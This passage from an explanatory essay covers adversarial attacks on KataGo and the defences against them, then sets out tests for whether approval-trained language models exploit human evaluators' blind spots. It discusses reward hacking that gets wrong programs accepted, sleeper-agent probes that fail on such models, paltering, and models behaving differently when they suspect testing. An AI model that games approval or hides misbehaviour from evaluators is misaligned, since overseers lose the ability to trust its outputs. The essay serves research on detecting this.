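KataGo is clearly strong overall. In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone head start, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported. Given that strength, the adversary's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that cycles of who beats whom become rarer among the strongest players. KataGo may play far better than people on average but still far from perfectly in its worst positions.

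Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first, which was to start well under 1% of its training games from positions based on the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly connect distant parts of the board.

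All three did well against the original adversary. The table shows how they did against newly trained ones.

| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
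| Nine rounds, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the top row found a new trick. It got KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. The others used variations on the looping group. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo often defended against one and failed against another.

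During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate a wide variety of attacks with less computation.

In a later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues combined transformer layers with the more usual kind, which lowered the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games played by the original adversary. All three earlier defences also resisted that adversary, so a new adversary would be a better test.

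KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because looping groups can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover with examples.

Wu traces the mistake to a rule of thumb. In Go, a group survives if it surrounds two secure empty points, called eyes. Players can usually tell whether an eye is secure by counting how many of its corners the opponent controls, but this can fail when the group forms a loop. The exception also surprises people at first, but they usually understand it after a few examples.

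The Go results also suggest that when a system's known trick stops working in tests on people, the system may still be able to learn a close variant. Retraining the original adversary to beat one defended version of KataGo took only 8% as much computation as the defence did.

### Changing the person

Letting a Go program search more positions is roughly like giving a person more time to think. One adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions, but another still won most of its games at a much higher search setting. Human errors probably vary in the same way, so more time might prevent some and do little about others.

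Researchers can therefore keep a system's outputs the same and change how much time, training, warning or help people have. Suppose people have to judge wrong answers from an ordinary model and from one that has learned to win approval. The figures here are invented:

| Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted, ordinary model | Wrong answers accepted, approval-trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
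| 3 minutes | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| 1 hour | 15% | 20% | 5 points |

The evidence of targeting is that the difference between the models shrank when people had more time, which would suggest that most of the trained model's advantage came from mistakes people make when rushed. The drop from 65% to 20% isn't evidence by itself, since extra time also helped people judge the ordinary model. If the difference had stayed at 25 points, the model might have exploited an error that time doesn't fix, or people might have lacked the information they needed.

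The original RLHF experiments can't show which of these is right, because Wen and colleagues used only one time limit for each task and left different skill levels to future work. Programmers spent an average of 558 of the 600 seconds allowed on each of the trained model's programs, so they had little time left to try harder. Asking people how sure they were would not have settled this either, because after the model's training, readers more often accepted wrong answers with complete confidence. Programmers were more cautious, and most of the increase in their mistaken approvals came at 75% confidence.

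A warning can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, it might lower acceptance of wrong answers from 65% to 45%, but also lower acceptance of right answers from 80% to 60%. A test with only wrong answers would make this warning look effective, so tests of warnings have to include plenty of right answers too.

A tool used to test for a blind spot should help people use information they already have, for example by highlighting the relevant sentence in a passage they can see. If a search engine helped them catch an invented statistic, this would only show that they had lacked information.

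Training people against a trick is most useful as a test when they don't know which version of it they will face. If they learn the general idea, as Go players seem to with looping groups, the system's advantage should shrink even when it uses new versions. If the advantage shrinks only for the versions they practiced against, they have the same problem as KataGo. Researchers would also need to give people the same amount of practice against an equally strong system that doesn't target them, because practice helps against almost any opponent.

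### Checking choices against an objective standard

A skilled player's moves are generally sound under analysis, while risky traps like Antimaia's are not. A strong chess engine can measure how much a trap worsens the position of the player who sets it and how much the opponent's reply then worsens the opponent's own position.

Suppose two programs each give up an average of 2 percentage points of winning chance per move, compared with the engine's choice. People lose their usual 4 points per move when replying to the first program, but 9 when replying to the second. The first program gains nothing from its mistakes, while the second gains 5 extra points for the 2 it gives up. Hamade and colleagues measured traps in much the same way when they compared the opposing Maia's errors after moves by the expector and by Leela.

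The extra mistakes could also come from complicated positions that are hard for anyone. Researchers can check this by having an engine of about the same strength as the people play from the same positions. If the engine makes just as many extra mistakes, the program is probably exploiting weaker play in general, but if people make many more, specifically human weaknesses are the better explanation.

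This method misses traps that don't weaken the program's position. When several moves are equally good, a program can choose the one people handle worst, and the engine will rate it as highly as the others. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, since every throw is equally good against a player who chooses at random.

Handicap games are hard to judge for the opposite reason. A bot that starts without its queen is already losing, so perfect analysis would rate every move as a loss. Engines still score some moves higher than others, but the scores don't directly show which move gives the bot its best practical chance. A low-scoring move could be a trap aimed at people or a sensible way to resist any imperfect opponent. Leela's handicap bots sometimes did worse when they examined more positions, so a move that looks better after a deeper search can have a lower chance of winning.

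The standard can also have weaknesses. If KataGo evaluated its own games against the adversary, it could rate the adversary's preparatory moves as mistakes and its own fatal moves as sound. A second program of the same type might make the same errors, since the looping attack worked on several Go programs. The best standard would be the position's final result under much deeper analysis, or the judgment of an expert who already knew the attack.

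For language models, an answer key or a full set of software tests can serve as the standard. A model that has become better at programming should pass more tests of every kind, including those that evaluators wouldn't think to write, while one that targets the evaluators may improve only on the tests they write. Researchers can therefore compare pass rates on the two kinds of tests before and after training, in addition to measuring how many wrong programs people accept.

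Many questions have no established correct answer. Fact-checkers can assess each claim in a political conversation, but they would miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. To check the whole argument, they would have to judge what a fair speaker would have mentioned, and people who disagree about a policy may disagree about that too.

### Looking inside the system

Some systems have a separate part that predicts the opponent. Researchers can change only that part and see whether the advantage disappears.

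Wang and colleagues varied how accurately an adversary predicted KataGo's replies. The adversary worked by making KataGo pass too early. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the adversary won 15% of games using a rough prediction that ignored KataGo's search, and 88% when it simulated that search exactly. Its own network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from a better model of its opponent. An exact simulation takes far more computation, and nobody can simulate a person exactly, but researchers could still replace a system's human model with a less accurate one. If the system then did worse against people but not against engines, its advantage over people would depend on predicting them.

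A system can also learn tactics that suit its target without keeping a separate model of that target. For example, the laboratory adversaries trained on people and on Q-learning lost most of their advantage when they switched targets, but someone who examined only one of them might not have known which target it suited.

Language models trained on approval usually have no separate predictor to remove, because the network that learned to predict people's ratings is only needed during training. One alternative is a probe, a simple program meant to detect some property of a language model's output from the model's internal activity. Researchers build a probe by recording this activity on labeled examples and finding a pattern that distinguishes examples with different labels.

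Wen and colleagues started from a probe that had worked well on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs when a particular trigger appeared. The probe compared the model's internal activity when it answered yes and when it answered no after being asked whether it was a helpful AI. It then checked which of the two the activity resembled while the model wrote a program. Wen and colleagues replaced this comparison with a small neural network and tried many settings to improve it.

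Accuracy here is measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect probe gives 100%. The original method had reached 99.3% on the sleeper agent, but even the best version did little better than guessing on the programs from the RLHF-trained model.

One explanation is that a trigger switched the sleeper agent between two ways of behaving, whereas the approval-trained model used the same process for its right and wrong programs. The approval-trained model may have had no internal sign that a program was wrong, since selecting for programs that pass simple tests doesn't require the model to recognise the remaining errors. The probe may also have learned the wrong pattern, because its training examples had nothing to do with programming.

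The result comes from one small model and one type of probe, so it doesn't rule out better methods. But it does show that a probe's success at detecting planted deception is a poor predictor of whether it will catch misleading answers that a model learned by accident.

Wrong answers can be honest mistakes, so even detecting them perfectly would not prove targeting. Stronger evidence would be that the model internally represents something about the user, such as how much they know, and uses it to choose errors the user is unlikely to notice. Finding such an estimate would not be enough, since a good teacher also needs to know what a student understands. Researchers would have to alter the estimate and test whether the model gives convincing wrong answers more often when it represents the user as less knowledgeable.

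### Where the tests run out

Persuasion has no equivalent of a chess engine, because nobody has built a listener that weighs every argument correctly. Language models are an imperfect substitute because they have weaknesses of their own, as the fake administrator's commands in Diplomacy showed. If an argument convinced people but not models, the people might have made a mistake, or the models might have wrongly rejected a good argument.

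Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing arguments for true and false positions, as in the conspiracy theory experiments, but only for questions with clear answers.

Simulated people make larger experiments possible, but they may lack the relevant human blind spots, especially in unusual situations like those the laboratory adversaries created. A system that can't exploit simulated people might therefore still exploit real ones.

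Recent language models often infer that researchers may be testing them, so a model that doesn't manipulate people in an experiment might still manipulate ordinary users.
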